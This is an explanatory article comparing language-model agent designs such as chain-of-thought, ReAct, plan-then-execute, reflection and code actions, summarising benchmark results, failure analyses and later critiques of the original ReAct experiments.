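# Reasoning, tool use and hybrid designs in language-model agents: success, speed, cost and autonomy

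## What are the designs being compared?

A language model is a program that continues text. It reads a passage, computes which tokens (words or parts of words) are likely to come next, picks one, appends it and repeats until the passage is complete. Companies that sell access to models charge by the number of tokens a model reads and writes. A model's abilities are stored in its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. Its parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone.

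The context window is the most text a model can take in at once. The instructions, the question and all the work so far have to fit inside it. *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which had a window of 4,096 tokens. *Select-then-Solve* (Zhou, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared designs on models with windows of 32,000 tokens (Alibaba's Qwen3), 128,000 (OpenAI's GPT-5) and a million (Google's Gemini 3 Flash).

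On its own, a model only produces text. To search the web or run a calculation, it has to write a request in an agreed format, which another program recognises and carries out. The request is called a tool call, and the result, which the program adds to the model's next input, is called an observation. The surrounding program, which builds the prompts, runs the tools and determines when to stop, is called the scaffold, or harness. Xu and colleagues point out that the commercial services through which most developers reach a model keep nothing between calls, so the scaffold has to send the whole history again at every step.

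A language-model agent consists of a model and a scaffold that work through a task together, and the designs below organise that work in different ways. Zhou and colleagues describe a design as a strategy that turns a task into a sequence of model calls, with or without tool calls, and ends in an answer. The same model can be used with any of these designs. The choice of design changes the model's instructions and the order of the steps, but not its weights.

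### Answering in one call

In direct answering, the scaffold sends the question and the model replies once, without tools or imposed steps. Zhou and colleagues note that a capable model may still reason through several steps internally before it replies.

Chain-of-thought (CoT) also uses a single call and no tools, but the model writes out intermediate steps before the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to do this by starting the prompt with a few problems solved step by step. In one problem, a man has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The ordinary prompt gave only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought prompt explained that two cans of three make six, and that five plus six is 11. The model then followed the same pattern on a new problem. Zhou and colleagues instead simply told the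 model to think step by step.

In CoT, the model reads each step it has written when producing the next, so it can use more computation on harder problems. It cannot bring in outside facts, so every date or name in the chain comes from the question or from knowledge stored in the model's parameters.

### Acting in a loop

An act-only agent has tools but writes no reasoning. The scaffold sends the model the question and a list of permitted actions, the model writes one action, and the scaffold executes it and appends the observation. This repeats until the model chooses the action that submits an answer. The question-answering agents in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Princeton University and Google, had three actions. The first searched Wikipedia for a page and returned its first five sentences, or five similar titles if no such page existed. The second found the next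 sentence containing a given phrase on that page, like a browser's find function. The third finished the task.

ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", is the same loop with written reasoning added. Before an action, the model writes a thought, which might break the question into parts, pick the relevant fact out of the last observation, or propose a different search because the last one returned nothing. Yao and colleagues wrote a handful of records of this loop by hand, put them in the prompt as demonstrations, and ran an unchanged model on new questions. They made the comparison designs by deleting parts of these records. Removing the thoughts leaves act-only, removing the actions and observations leaves CoT, and removing all three leaves direct answering.

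Going from direct answering to ReAct gives the model both tools and written reasoning between tool calls. Only a study that also includes act-only or CoT can show which of the two caused a difference in results.

Current ReAct prompts are often stricter than the original. The one in *DeReAct* (2026) requires exactly one thought and one action per response and adds "Do NOT plan multiple steps ahead." In the original, Yao and colleagues asked for a thought at every step only on question-answering tasks. On long tasks with many small actions, such as moving objects around a simulated house, they let the model choose when to write a thought.

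### What a thought is, formally

Yao and colleagues start from an ordinary agent. At time t it receives an observation oₜ and chooses an action aₜ from a set A of things it can do. Its choice depends on the context, which is everything so far:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

ReAct enlarges the set of actions from A to Â = A ∪ L, where L is the space of language, meaning any text the model could write. An action that comes from L is a thought. It does nothing to the outside world, so no observation comes back. Its only effect is on the context, which grows by the thought itself:

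cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ)

An action from A, by contrast, goes to a search engine or something else outside the model, and the action and its result are then added to the context.

Thoughts can help when the next action is hard to work out from the context in one step. If the right action depends on comparing facts from several observations, the agent can state the comparison in a thought and then use it to choose the action. The drawback is that L is unbounded, so an agent could not learn from scratch which thoughts would help. Yao and colleagues therefore rely on a large model already trained on a great deal of human writing.

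### Planning before acting

In plan-then-execute designs, the model writes the steps before it takes any of them. ReWOO, built by Xu and colleagues, is a strict version in which tool results cannot change the plan. A planner, which is one model call, lists all the steps and names a tool for each. It gives each future result a placeholder (#E1, #E2 and so on) so that later steps can refer to it. Workers then run the tools in order and replace the placeholders with the results. A solver, which is a final model call, reads the plan and the results and writes the answer.

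Other versions are looser. Zhou and colleagues use a planning prompt that asks only for a numbered list, then an execution prompt under which the model carries out the list with tools but can't write a new plan. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a re-planning phase after a failed step, and also describes a hybrid in which the model plans at a high level and runs a ReAct loop inside each step. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) covers prompts that ask for a plan and then a solution, without tools. Agents that share the label may or may not be able to revise their plans, and results for one version may not apply to another.

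A ReAct agent's first thought is often a short plan, but that plan is only text in the context, and the model may stop following it at the next step. In ReWOO, the scaffold executes the plan as a program.

### Checking, and acting through code

Reflection adds criticism and revision to an attempt. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes the simplest form, in which one model drafts an answer, writes feedback on it and revises it. Earlier drafts and feedback stay in the prompt so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake. The cycle stops after a set number of rounds or when the feedback identifies nothing left to fix. Because the same model writes both the answer and the feedback, the feedback may miss errors that come from something false the model learned in training.

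*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea across whole attempts. An actor, which may be a CoT or ReAct agent, tries the task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt failed, another model call uses the record to generate a note on what went wrong, which the actor receives on its next try. *Reflexion* usually keeps only the last one to three notes, to stay within the context window. The evaluator can be another model call, a hand-written rule, a set of software tests or a comparison with the known right answer, which is seldom available outside experiments.

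In most agents, a tool call names one tool and its inputs in a fixed format. In the code-as-action design, described in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the model writes Python instead. The scaffold runs the code, and the output or error message becomes the observation. Because code has variables and loops, a single action can call one tool on ten inputs or pass one tool's output to another. The fixed format would need a separate action for each call. Running model-written code can be dangerous, so the scaffold has to confine it.

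The last two designs can be combined with ReAct, whereas direct answering is an alternative to it. Reflection can be added to almost any other design, and an agent can write its actions as code inside a ReAct loop or as steps of a plan. Zhou and colleagues test a further variant, ReCode, in which the model writes a program with gaps and then fills them one by one.

### One question, five ways

Yao and colleagues' demonstrations include a question about which magazine came first, *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women*. The first four versions here follow their records, and the fifth uses ReWOO's notation for the same question.

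Under direct answering, the model reads only the question and replies "Arthur's Magazine". The reply doesn't show why a wrong answer is wrong, or whether a correct one came from knowledge or a lucky guess.

With CoT, the model writes that *Arthur's Magazine* began in 1844 and *First for Women* in 1989, that 1844 is earlier, and that the answer is therefore *Arthur's Magazine*. A reader can now check the reasoning, but both dates still come from parametric knowledge, and the model would reason from a false date in the same way. Because these dates are 145 years apart, even a badly misremembered one would still give the right answer. If the magazines had been founded a year apart, a small error could change the answer.

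The act-only agent first searches for *Arthur's Magazine* and reads that it was an American literary periodical published in Philadelphia from 1844 to 1846. It then searches for *First for Women*, without first writing down what it still needs to find, and reads that the magazine started in 1989. Both dates are now in its context, and it gives its final answer without writing out the comparison. Comparing two dates from two short passages this way is easy, but combining six facts spread over twenty passages is much harder.

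A ReAct agent runs the same two searches. It first writes a thought that it must look up both magazines and see which started first. After the first observation, it notes the year 1844 and that it should search for *First for Women* next. After the second, it notes 1989, compares the two years and finishes. If a search had returned the wrong page, the agent could have noted this in its next thought and tried again. In another of the demonstrations, a search for "High Plains" returns a notice that the name covers two distinct regions, and the agent then decides to search for the one in the United States. But a mistaken thought stays in the context and can affect everything after it, and a model that doesn't recognise a dead end may repeat the same search until the scaffold stops it.

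The plan-then-execute agent commits to both searches before it has seen anything:

`#E1 = Wikipedia[Arthur's Magazine]`
`#E2 = Wikipedia[First for Women]`

The model has only the question while it plans. The scaffold then runs the two searches, which could run in parallel because neither depends on the other, and the solver reads both results and answers. The plan can fail if it assumes a result will contain information that turns out to be missing. If the opening lines of one article had left out the founding year, a ReAct agent could have looked for it further down the page, but this plan has no step for that. Xu and colleagues give the example of a plan that looks up a person and then extracts their age from a result that doesn't contain it. In one of the records they print, the first search finds no matching page, but the next planned step, a question to a language model, runs anyway.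 That model returns the right name, which can only have come from its parametric knowledge.

| Design | Source of the two dates | Where the comparison takes place | Model calls | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | Parametric knowledge, unstated | Inside the model | 1 | 0 |
| CoT | Parametric knowledge, written out | In the written steps | 1 | 0 |
| Act-only | Search results | Inside the model | 3 | 2 |
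| ReAct | Search results, noted in thoughts | In the last thought | 3 | 2 |
| Plan-then-execute (ReWOO form) | Search results | Inside the model, in the solver's call | 2 | 2 |

The call counts are for a run in which every search works the first time and the ReAct agent writes each thought and its action in one response.

### The four measures

Success rate is the share of tasks that a design gets right. What counts as right depends on the task, and the scoring rule can change the success rate. Zhou and colleagues run code against tests, match numbers in mathematics, and compare the wording of answers to factual questions, sometimes with a language model as judge. Xu and colleagues added a model as judge because a strict text comparison would mark "CA." wrong when the expected answer was "California".

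Elapsed time runs from when the task arrives to the final answer, including the time the model spends writing and waiting for tools. A loop has to take its steps one after another, so two designs that use the same number of tokens can have quite different elapsed times.

Cost means the tokens a design uses and what the provider charges for them, plus any tool fees. If a design keeps re-sending its history, its cost rises faster than the number of steps. Because a cheap design may fail on most tasks, the more useful figure is often cost per correct answer, which is total spending divided by the number of tasks solved. A design that costs 2 cents a task and solves half of them costs 4 cents per correct answer, while one that costs 3 cents a task and solves 90% costs about 3.3 cents.

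Autonomy is how far the model, rather than a person or a fixed program, decides the next step while the task runs. It has no natural unit, so it is better treated as a description of a design than as a measurement. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of agent architectures by Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), assesses agents on cost, latency (the delay before a result), accuracy, security and stability, but not on autonomy. In the magazine example, the ReAct agent chose each search after seeing the last result and decided when to stop, while the ReWOO agent made all its choices before the searches began. The scaffold can narrow the model's choices further. Arunkumar and colleagues describe systems in which developers set the allowed order of steps and the points where a person must approve, while the model makes the decisions within each step. Unlike a higher success rate,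 more autonomy is not always better, because an agent that can change course when a search fails can also change course when nobody wanted it to.

Some published comparisons use models with different weights. Yao and colleagues also trained smaller models on 3,000 successful ReAct records, and Xu and colleagues trained a small model to write plans. Reasoning models are a stronger case, because their training already disposes them to reason at length before they answer or act. In such cases, a difference between two agents may come from the training as well as the design.

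## What did the first ReAct experiments find?

When ReAct was introduced in October 2022, researchers mostly studied written reasoning and tool use separately. Yao and colleagues tested the combination on four tasks, two involving facts and two set in simulated environments, a household and an online shop. They used PaLM-540B, a Google model that had 540 billion weights and was unavailable to outsiders. For the main results, they didn't train it further and relied on prompts with one to six worked examples.

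### Questions and claims

Each question in HotpotQA requires facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, and an answer counts only if its wording matches the stored answer exactly. In FEVER, the model has to decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or contains too little information to tell. Yao and colleagues gave the model only the question or claim, so it had to use parametric knowledge or the Wikipedia actions described earlier. They deliberately kept the search tool weak so that the model would have to work out in words what to look up.

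The HotpotQA prompt had six examples and the FEVER prompt had three. Adding more didn't improve the scores. In the results below, "CoT with a vote" means the model wrote 21 separate reasoning chains and the most common answer became the final one.

| Method (PaLM-540B) | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | FEVER, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| CoT | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| CoT with a vote | 33.4 | 60.4 |
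| Act-only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| CoT with a vote, then ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| ReAct, then CoT with a vote | 35.1 | 62.0 |

ReAct beat act-only by about two points on both tasks. On HotpotQA it lost to CoT and even to direct answering, although neither looked anything up. On FEVER it beat CoT by 4.6 points. Yao and colleagues say this is because true and false claims may differ by a single detail. One claim was that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010. CoT accepted the year and supported the claim, while the ReAct agent looked the film up, found that the year was 2007 and refuted the claim. The act-only agent made the same search but still supported the claim.

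The gaps on HotpotQA are too small to rank the designs with much confidence. To compare PaLM with OpenAI's GPT-3, Yao and colleagues ran ReAct again on 500 randomly chosen questions. PaLM scored 29.4, compared with 27.4 before, and GPT-3 scored 30.8. PaLM's two-point change is as large as CoT's lead over ReAct. All of these scores were far below those of systems trained for the tasks, which reached 67.5 on HotpotQA and 89.5 on FEVER. Yao and colleagues report that those systems were trained on about 140,000 and 90,000 examples, respectively.

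### Why the designs failed

To find out why CoT and ReAct went wrong on HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues drew 50 correct and 50 incorrect records at random from each design and labelled all 200 by hand.

| Label | ReAct (%) | CoT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *Correct answers* | | |
| Sound reasoning and facts | 94 | 86 |
| Invented reasoning or facts | 6 | 14 |
| *Incorrect answers* | | |
| Reasoning error | 47 | 16 |
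| Search returned nothing useful | 23 | – |
| Invented reasoning or facts | 0 | 56 |
| Right answer, worded differently from the stored one | 29 | 28 |

Exact matching marked many correct answers wrong. It rejected CoT's answer "Psych", for example, because the stored answer was a whole sentence about the television series. If the shares found in the labelled examples hold for the full test, exact matching lowered each design's score by about 20 points, so it had little effect on their ranking. Correct answers with invented support affect the ranking more. If only correct answers with sound reasoning count, ReAct scores about 26% and CoT about 25%, and CoT's lead disappears.

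In a ReAct record, a fact usually appears in the text before the model has to use it. Once an observation gives a film's year as 2007, the model's next thought will most likely repeat that year. In CoT, the model has no observation to copy from, so it writes a plausible year whether or not it has learned the right one. For example, one CoT response gave 1916 as the founding year of a scientific journal that began in 1909.

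But the same loop restricts the reasoning. A CoT chain can set out a whole argument at once, while a ReAct agent has to stop after each thought to act. If the observation contains nothing useful, the next thought has little to build on, and Yao and colleagues found that the agent then had trouble recovering. Some plans were also poor from the start. One agent was asked for the middle name of an actress who appeared in *Hairspray* with nine named performers, and it began looking up the nine one at a time.

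One kind of failure occurred only with ReAct. The model repeated an earlier thought and action, received the same observation and continued in a loop. Yao and colleagues suspected that the cause was greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. When a thought and action are already in the context, repeating them can be the most likely continuation, and greedy decoding then always picks it. The researchers suggested that a decoding method that keeps several continuations open might help, but left this to later work.

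### The first fallback rules

CoT usually failed by inventing facts, while ReAct usually failed because of errors in reasoning or search. Yao and colleagues therefore combined them, switching from one to the other when the first seemed to be failing.

For the CoT half they used self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had proposed a few months earlier in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The model answers the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens so that the reasoning varies, and the method keeps only the most common final answer. The idea is that many correct lines of reasoning lead to the one right answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong ones. With 40 chains per question, PaLM-540B's score on a set of grade-school maths problems rose from 56.5% to 74.4%.

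Wang and colleagues also found that an answer was more likely to be right when more chains agreed on it. The probabilities the model assigned to its chains were a poor guide because they were nearly identical. Agreement therefore gives a rough measure of how far to trust an answer from parametric knowledge, but only if answers are short enough to compare.

Yao and colleagues sampled 21 chains per question and wrote two rules:

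- **ReAct first.** If the ReAct agent has not answered within seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER, the scaffold takes the majority answer of the 21 chains instead. Longer runs did not help. Of the ReAct records that ended in a correct answer, only 0.84% took seven steps on HotpotQA and 1.33% took five on FEVER.
- **CoT first.** If the most common answer gets fewer than half of the votes, which with 21 chains means ten or fewer, the scaffold runs ReAct. Yao and colleagues treat a split vote as a sign that the model's own knowledge may not settle the question.

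The ReAct-first rule scored highest on HotpotQA, at 35.1, and the CoT-first rule scored highest on FEVER, at 64.6. On HotpotQA the vote alone raised CoT from 29.4 to 33.4, and the fallback added another 1.7 points. On FEVER the vote and the fallback each added about four points. Both hybrids matched the 21-chain vote with only three to five chains.

Both rules start with a fixed design and switch only at a sign of trouble, instead of choosing a design to suit the question. They therefore miss errors that come without such a sign. The ReAct-first rule misses a wrong answer from an agent that finishes on time, and the CoT-first rule misses a false fact that all 21 chains agree on. The CoT-first rule also requires generating all 21 chains for every question, including the easy ones.

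### Training smaller models

ReAct was the worst of the four basic designs on HotpotQA with the smaller versions of PaLM, which have 8 and 62 billion weights. Yao and colleagues thought this was because it is difficult to learn both reasoning and acting from a few examples in a prompt. They then had PaLM-540B produce 3,000 ReAct records that ended in a correct answer, trained the smaller models to reproduce them, and did the same for the other designs.

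After training, ReAct was the best of the four. The trained 8-billion model using ReAct beat every prompted design on the 62-billion model, and the trained 62-billion model beat every prompted design on the 540-billion one. Yao and colleagues argue that training on direct answers or CoT mostly teaches a model particular facts, some of them invented, which are of little use on new questions, while training on Act-only or ReAct records teaches it how to look things up. They tested this on only one benchmark, but it suggests that a design too hard for a model to follow from a prompt may still be the best one for that model after training.

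### A simulated house and a simulated shop

ALFWorld is a text game set in a house. The agent types commands such as "go to cabinet 1" to complete one of six types of task, such as putting a clean knife on a countertop. A game can have more than 50 locations and take an expert more than 50 steps. Yao and colleagues wrote out three example games with occasional thoughts for each task type. They made six prompts from different ordered pairs of these examples and tested them on 134 new games. The examples matched the type of task in the game being played.

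ReAct solved 71% of the games with its best prompt and 57% on average over six prompts. The act-only agent solved 45% with its best prompt, less than the 48% ReAct solved with its worst. BUTLER, an agent trained to imitate 100,000 expert games for each task type, solved 37%. With GPT-3 instead of PaLM, ReAct solved 78%.

The difference between 71% and 45% may overstate the benefit of the thoughts. The scores that Yao and colleagues list for each task type don't average to their overall scores, apparently because they took the best of the six prompts separately for each type. Combined over the 134 games, the scores by type come to about 75% for ReAct and 63% for act-only, a gap less than half as large.

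One pair of records shows how the thoughts helped. Both agents found the knife. The ReAct agent then wrote that it had the knife and next had to clean it at the sink, and it solved the task. The act-only agent tried to clean the knife at a countertop and got the reply "Nothing happens." It then kept repeating the same few commands without ever going to the sink.

Yao and colleagues also tested whether the content of the thoughts mattered. In Inner Monologue, an earlier system for robots, the written text mostly restated the state of the environment and the current goal. To imitate this, the researchers limited the thoughts in their examples to breaking down the current goal and naming the current subgoal. The thoughts did not note when a subgoal was complete, work out the next one or use common sense about where an object might be. The best prompt of this kind solved 53% of the games, against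 71% for ordinary ReAct, although it did better on the cleaning tasks.

WebShop is a simulated store with 1.18 million real products. The agent gets an instruction, such as a request for a nightstand with a nickel finish under $140, and has to find and buy a product that meets every requirement. With one example in the prompt, ReAct succeeded on 40.0% of 500 instructions and act-only on 30.1%. An agent trained on 1,012 human shopping records reached 29.1%, and human experts reached 59.6%. One instruction was for a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon banana chips under $50. The act-only agent bought the first result, a strawberry banana product for $85. The ReAct agent wrote down why the first two results didn't fit, opened the third and chose the right flavour and pack size.

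### Were the examples doing the work?

Each ALFWorld prompt contained two solved games of the same type as the test game. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati argued in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (May 2024) that the high scores came from this similarity, not from the interleaved thoughts. They used the original prompts and code with newer models and changed only the examples. A longer version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added act-only runs and WebShop.

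They changed the examples in three ways. First, they moved all the thoughts into one block before the first action. They call this CoT, which it resembles, but the agent still acts in a loop. Second, they replaced the thoughts with a placebo that told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step. Third, they made the examples less like the test game by swapping nouns for synonyms or showing a different type of task.

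| Success on ALFWorld (%) | Act-only | ReAct | All thoughts first | Placebo thoughts | ReAct, both examples of another task type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30.0 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.0 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 6.6 |

The evidence that the examples matter is strong. When both examples came from another task type, every model scored below 7%, although the types share up to 80% of their actions. Even small changes could lower scores sharply. GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped from 27.6% to 1.6% when the examples used words like "cupboard" for "cabinet", though Claude 3 Opus dropped only to 50%. When the examples showed how to place one object and the task was to place two, GPT-3.5 Instruct dropped from 52% to 9%. A prompt with one example of each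 of the six types worked about as well as the original prompt on the models that had room for it. With one matching example and one of another type, GPT-3.5 Instruct fell from 50.7% to 17.9%, while the other models stayed within about seven points of their original scores. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the models imitated the closest example rather than reasoning about the task.

Bhambri and colleagues have weaker evidence that the thoughts don't matter. Placebo thoughts did no harm to GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4, but they cut Claude 3 Opus's score from 56.6% to 30%. Act-only was far better than ReAct on GPT-4, somewhat better on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and worse on the other two models. To save money, they ran GPT-4 and Claude on only 60 games, where chance can move a score near 50% by about 13 points in either direction. Except on GPT-4, most of the differences between act-only and ReAct are no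 larger than that. Whether written thoughts help therefore seems to depend on the model, which is a narrower conclusion than theirs.

The scaffold also affected some scores. GPT-4o scored zero with every ALFWorld prompt, including act-only, because it added explanations to its commands and the program reading them expected the command alone. On WebShop, every design scored 8% or less on every model, against 40% for ReAct in the original study. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that their own sample of shopping instructions was less similar to the example in the prompt. A difference in the set-up could also explain the drop. The scores are too low to compare the designs reliably.

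The critique doesn't undermine all of the 2022 findings. The act-only and ReAct prompts for PaLM contained the same example games, so similarity between examples and tests can't explain why ReAct did better than act-only. It may well explain why two examples were enough to beat agents trained on thousands of games. Prompts that don't interleave thoughts with actions also depend on matching examples. When all the thoughts came first, GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate fell from 46.6% to 10.4% if both examples were of another task type. Verma and colleagues didn't test HotpotQA or FEVER, but wrote that prompting methods for other reasoning problems needed the same scrutiny. The prompts for those two tasks used one fixed, randomly chosen set of examples for every question, so the objection about matched task types doesn't apply to them directly.

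ReAct's scores on ALFWorld still vary widely between models. In *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), it solved 61% of the games with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, but two other models got no score because the game rejected their badly formed commands. In *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026), it solved 38.8% with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, with 95.8% of the simplest tasks solved but none of the cleaning tasks. *SGG-ReflAct* (Jung and Jung, 2026) reached 90.3% with GPT-4o, the model that had scored zero in the critique, using a design that plans subgoals first and checks progress against them at every step. The ALFWorld prompts in *Verify–Backtrack Loop* (2026) still include an example matched to the type of task, a practice that Verma and colleagues criticised.

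## When does acting beat reasoning alone?

In the first ReAct experiments, looking things up beat chain-of-thought reasoning on FEVER but not on HotpotQA. Whether tools help depends largely on what the model lacks, because they can fill three different gaps.

The simplest case for acting is a missing fact, which longer reasoning can't supply. The second is exact computation. The question contains everything needed, but without a tool the model has to write out each step, and a long calculation gives it many chances to make a mistake or reach its length limit. The third is the current state of an environment, such as what a web page shows after a click or whether a drawer the agent just opened contains a knife. This information may not exist when the task arrives, and the agent's own actions change it.

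A stronger model narrows the first two gaps because it knows more and calculates more reliably, but the third remains for any model that can't observe its environment.

### What a code interpreter adds

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, gave a formal account of why tools extend a model. They studied a model that can run Python code while it reasons. Their starting point is the model's support, the set of texts it could produce for a given prompt. A text that would appear once in a billion billion tries is of no practical use, so they set a threshold ε and count only texts at least that likely:

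supp(p, ε) = { y : p(y | x) ≥ ε }

Here x is the prompt, y is a complete text and p is the probability the model gives y. Earlier theoretical work showed that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, only shifts probability among texts the model could already produce, so an answer with zero probability before training still has zero probability afterwards.

To prove that a tool enlarges the support, Lin and Xu use a deliberately artificial problem. Its solution needs the output of a random oracle, an imaginary black box that returns m random bits for each new input and the same bits whenever the input repeats. A model that can call the box copies the result. A model that can't must guess, and it guesses right with probability 2⁻ᵐ. If the two models are otherwise identical, then for any solution y* that contains the output

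p_text(y* | x) = p_tool(y* | x) × 2⁻ᵐ

With 20 bits, the text-only model is about a million times less likely to write the solution. With enough bits, its probability of doing so falls below any threshold the tool-using model meets.

This proof is about missing facts. Nothing in the question determines what the box will return, so no calculation could replace the call. A model could work through a long sum in writing, however, and Lin and Xu cover that case with an argument about length. They call a strategy feasible under a budget of B tokens if the model can carry it out in some text that uses no more than B tokens. A Python loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens, while writing out the checks takes at least ten million. So for any budget, only the program fits once the problem is large enough. The budget also counts what the tool returns, so the advantage shrinks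 if the model has to read back a long result.

Both arguments also require that the model lose nothing by gaining a tool, and Lin and Xu say that it can always decline to use the tool. It could, but a model with a strong habit of calling tools may still write the good text-only solution less often than before.

Their experiment found a few such losses. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to use Python on 10,000 maths problems and tested it on 512 hard competition problems. A problem counted as solved if any of a model's 256 attempts was correct. 15.4% of the problems were solved only by the tool-using model, and another 1.8% only by the text-only model. The text-only model seems to have been Qwen3-8B as released, in which case some of the gain came from the extra training.

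The gain extended beyond problems that call for a standard algorithm. On the problems that Gemini 2.5 Pro rated least suited to computation, the tool-using model was still about nine percentage points ahead. Its records show it running short programs to test a conjecture before trying to prove it. The benefit varies by subject, however. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) also found that an interpreter let models solve more problems, but performance on geometry hardly improved.

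Tools can also reduce what a model has to memorise. For the task of judging whether a + b = c, *T1* (2025) proves that a near-optimal learner with a tool that checks sums need not store any information about its training examples, because the tool replaces the table of sums.

### The Tower of Hanoi, with and without Python

Knowing how to solve a puzzle is different from carrying out the solution. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 7 disks need 127 moves and 13 disks need 8,191.

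In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Apple researchers had reasoning models write out every move of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle without tools. Success collapsed at about the same number of disks whether or not the prompt contained the full algorithm. In *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), critics replied by asking several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They reported very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens but called the test preliminary.

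Song, Yue and Zhang (2025) ran the fuller experiment in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, testing DeepSeek-V3, Qwen 3 and their reasoning versions with five runs per puzzle size. In one condition, the model wrote a program and Python ran it, while in another the model wrote a program and then worked through it in text. The table gives the DeepSeek results at the largest size, 13.

| Puzzle | Model | No tool | Model works through its program | Python runs the program |
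|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | DeepSeek-V3 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 5/5 |
| Tower of Hanoi | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0/5 | 0/5 | 5/5 |
| Blocks World | DeepSeek-V3 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 1/5 |
| Blocks World | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0/5 | 1/5 | 5/5 |
| Checker Jumping | DeepSeek-V3 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Checker Jumping | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |

A code interpreter removes execution errors, but the model still has to find the right algorithm. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models had the right method but made mistakes carrying it out, and Python fixed this completely. Blocks World, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks, also required a program that few textbooks include, and only the reasoning models wrote it reliably. No model solved Checker Jumping at any tested size, with or without Python.

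*The Deterministic Horizon* tries to locate the point at which a model should hand work over to tools. On tasks where a single wrong step ruins the answer, it found that leading models became unreliable beyond roughly 19 to 31 steps. The number of steps is only a rough guide, though. DeepSeek-R1 solved the 7-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 127 moves, without tools in all five of Song and colleagues' runs. One explanation, from the critics of the Apple study, is that each Hanoi move follows from a trivial rule, while a shorter puzzle may offer many choices at every step.

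### Seeing the state of an environment

An agent on a website can't know in advance what the next page will contain. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) compared an agent that planned everything at the start with one that chose each step after seeing the current page. The planner's actions matched 58% of the steps in a human's record of the same task, against 82% for the step-by-step agent. These percentages don't measure whether the agents finished the task, and both agents took at least about twice as many steps as people.

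*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) reports a larger comparison, of 12 models on 300 matched samples. Every model did better, by 34 points on average, when it planned one step at a time with feedback than when it wrote a complete plan at once. Part of that gap exists because naming the next step is easier than naming all of them.

Feedback helps much less when the task description already contains the whole starting position and all the rules. In *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 on 102 block-stacking problems, with three minutes for each. In the direct version, the model wrote a complete plan and, if a checker rejected it, started again without being told why. In the agent version, the model made one move at a time in a simulator, saw the new state, and could reset to the beginning. In single runs,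 the agent solved 66.7% of the problems and the direct version 63.7%, a difference of three problems. The agent used 5.7 times as many tokens per solution.

Göbel and colleagues attribute the small gain to the simulator's feedback, which confirmed that a move was allowed but not that it brought the goal closer. By contrast, when a coding agent's test fails, the agent learns that the program is wrong and often where. This explanation is plausible, but the direct version also had an outside signal, because the checker indicated when to try again. Göbel and colleagues propose feedback that includes a measure of distance from the goal, which would test the explanation directly.

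### Why acting can hurt

A tool call can make an agent's reasoning worse, even when the tool returns a correct result. The ReAct experiments showed that an unhelpful search result can derail the reasoning that follows. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka studied 1,679 competition maths problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient. They found that models with an interpreter used its output as a substitute for reasoning, and wrote solutions that looked correct but lacked a coherent justification.

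Acting one step at a time can also make a model fail at a problem it could solve in a single answer. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 play the Tower of Hanoi through tool calls. The program blocked illegal moves, returned the new position after each move, and kept the full history in view. The models still failed at smaller sizes than when they wrote out all the moves in one answer. They returned to earlier positions and repeated the same moves from there, and with 8 disks they reused an earlier continuation about 40% of the time. Su and colleagues suggest that a single answer may benefit from solutions memorised in training, which a model playing move by move can't recite. They tested one puzzle, with a single run per setting.

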